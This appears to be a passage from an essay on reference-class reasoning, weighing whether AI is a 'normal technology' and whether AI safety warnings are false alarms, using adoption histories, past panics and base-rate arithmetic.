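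People on the other side compare AI to the tractor and the power loom, seeing it as a more capable rival that displaces whoever did the work before. The main reason, given in theahura's blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), is that AI may come to cover the full range of human ability, as no earlier technology did. The post suggests that a company could pay enough people to let it record them doing a task, then use the recordings to train the next model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their essay is probably popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

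Both classes have a selection problem. A class that contains only cases in which a rival displaced the old worker has a displacement rate of 100 percent by definition. An unbiased class would also include rivals that people wrongly expected to displace someone, such as the railways and bicycles that were supposed to replace the horse. Technologies are called general-purpose only after they have spread, and all the earlier ones needed people to run them.

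Much of the evidence from late 2026 fits both views. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares how long each technology took to go from a breakthrough to a usable product. Electricity took fourteen years, from Edison's first power station to the Niagara transmission line. Computing took six, from the 1971 microprocessor to the first popular home computers. AI also took six, from an image-recognition program in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Computing then took about four more years to reach a mass standard, the IBM PC, and AI took about four more to reach its own, ChatGPT. The paper concludes that the spread of AI at work has been fast but has precedents.

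That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though the result depends on the choice of milestones. GPT-2 was hardly a product for most people. If ChatGPT was the first usable one, AI took ten years instead of six. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians, also holds that people are adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

Those who expect faster change reply that past rates of adoption won't apply to AI that can install itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their view that advanced systems might adapt to an organization, remove the obstacles to their own use and learn on the job. Proponents of this view also cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months, but that is weak evidence because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one.

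AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, so solving a math problem doesn't contradict them. Slow adoption is also compatible with theahura's claim, which is about what AI will eventually be able to do.

Each side also admits that its position is close to a tautology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis, properly understood, is a very weak claim about the many steps between a new ability and its effects on society. theahura says it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left if AI can do everything better than people. That is slightly overstated, because the price of computing and people's liking for human company also matter. Once both sides have explained their positions, the choice of reference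 class makes little difference. They mainly disagree about whether AI will be able to do nearly everything, and whether people and institutions will still limit how fast it spreads if it can.

Narayanan comes close to saying this in his 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. That condition is sensible, but it means the reference class holds only as long as the break that the other side predicts does not happen.

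Future hiring could better distinguish the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. It would support their view if companies with the best AI systems keep hiring people to supervise those systems. If those companies soon hand the supervision to AI and the supervisors' jobs disappear, tractors would look like the better comparison.

### Are AI safety advocates crying wolf?

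Some critics say that people have always panicked about new technology and that the worry about AI is one more panic. A separate charge is that AI safety advocates themselves keep giving warnings that don't come true.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a scholarly version of the first charge. It cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared technologies from early portable cameras to drones and then got used to them, and suggests that some concerns about AI may fade in the same way. They may, but a fear can fade even if it was correct. People who feared that strangers would photograph them in public were right, and most of us have stopped minding.

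The usual reply is that earlier panics were smaller and that experts did not share them. This is true of the examples people mention most. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, a much smaller harm than human extinction. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop a particle collider that he thought would destroy the Earth, physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. Experts have no such agreement about AI, and some of the people warning about it also build it.

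But the reply is wrong as a general rule. Mueller lists eminent people who predicted the end of civilization. After the First World War, a British prime minister, thinking of chemical weapons, said the next war would wipe out European civilization. H. G. Wells later wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and unavoidable. These warnings resemble those about AI in both their scale and the standing of the people who gave them.

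Mueller's examples are good evidence that eminent people can be far too certain, but weaker evidence that the dangers were small, because a nuclear war that did not happen may still have been likely. Any list of past warnings of human extinction will also contain only false ones, however large the danger was, because nobody would be left to compile the list if one had come true.

Mazur's results are more useful for judging a warning than its similarity to old panics. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone instead of amid other scares. The amount of hype made no difference. AI warnings get a mixed score on this test. Some come from published experiments and others from resignation letters and television interviews,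 and they now appear alongside many other warnings. The test is a rough guide at best, since Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides would have scored badly. She was writing as a journalist for a public already worried by other scares.

The second charge grew louder after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one such wave of concern a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a group that campaigns against AI, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) says that none of the industry's warnings has come true. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story.

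A warning has failed only if its date has passed without the predicted event, or if people have since ruled out what it described. The 2023 letter set no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted that year that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so he can't be shown wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Several of Jones's examples, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone within two years, are failed promises rather than failed warnings. They are a reason to distrust technology executives, but they aren't evidence about people who warn of disaster.

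A few years without disaster are also weak evidence against a modest risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at about 10 percent. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of getting through the first four years safely would be 96 percent. After four safe years, a reader who began undecided between this forecast and no risk at all should lower their confidence in the forecast only from 50 percent to 49. If the forecast were 90 percent, their confidence should fall from 50 percent to 28. Most people who worry about AI expect the risk to grow as the technology becomes more capable, so safe early years are even weaker evidence against their view.

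Advocates are still partly to blame for the charge, because some have proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, and such proposals are easy to interpret as predictions. Forecasts without dates can never be proved wrong, so it is fair to give them less weight. Jones also asks for evidence that AI can improve itself and says there is none. That is too strong, since Narayanan, who is not an alarmist, says AI is advancing very rapidly at software engineering and AI research.

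Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, takes a more careful position than most critics. He rejects extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but thinks many of AI's risks are real. A person can reasonably believe both, and "crying wolf" describes the disagreement poorly because it treats every warning about AI as the same.

### Three uses of a story

A story can be useful in an argument even if it doesn't help estimate a base rate. How much its factual errors matter depends on what the teller is using it for.

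One real case is enough to prove that something can happen, even if the account gets many details wrong, such as how long horses took to lose their work. But the event must have happened, so the story that *The Times* predicted streets buried in manure doesn't count as proof unless somebody finds the prediction. Even a true case proves only that the thing is possible under similar conditions.

When a story is used as a **guide to mechanism**, the teller claims to know how one thing led to another and expects the same process again. Dates and totals can be somewhat wrong, but the cause and the order of events have to be right. A mistake about when breeders stopped raising horses would matter a great deal to someone who argues that investment falls before employment does. Leaving out a cause is as harmful as inventing one, since anyone who thinks fear alone ruined Kodak will expect boldness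 to save the next company.

A base rate counts outcomes, so it can be correct even when the explanations for those outcomes are wrong. A ferry company that closed counts as a closure even if everyone is wrong about why it closed. The exception is a danger that people may have averted. Nobody can classify Y2K without deciding what the repairs achieved, so a mistake about the cause also makes the count wrong.

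The size of the class matters most. With two cases, recoding one moves the estimate by 25 percentage points. With Mazur's 31, it moves the estimate by 3. Errors in a large class may also cancel out if some count false alarms as true and others count true alarms as false, but five errors in the same direction would move the estimate from Mazur's sample by 15 points. Checking every date and quotation won't fix a sample that people filled with famous failures.
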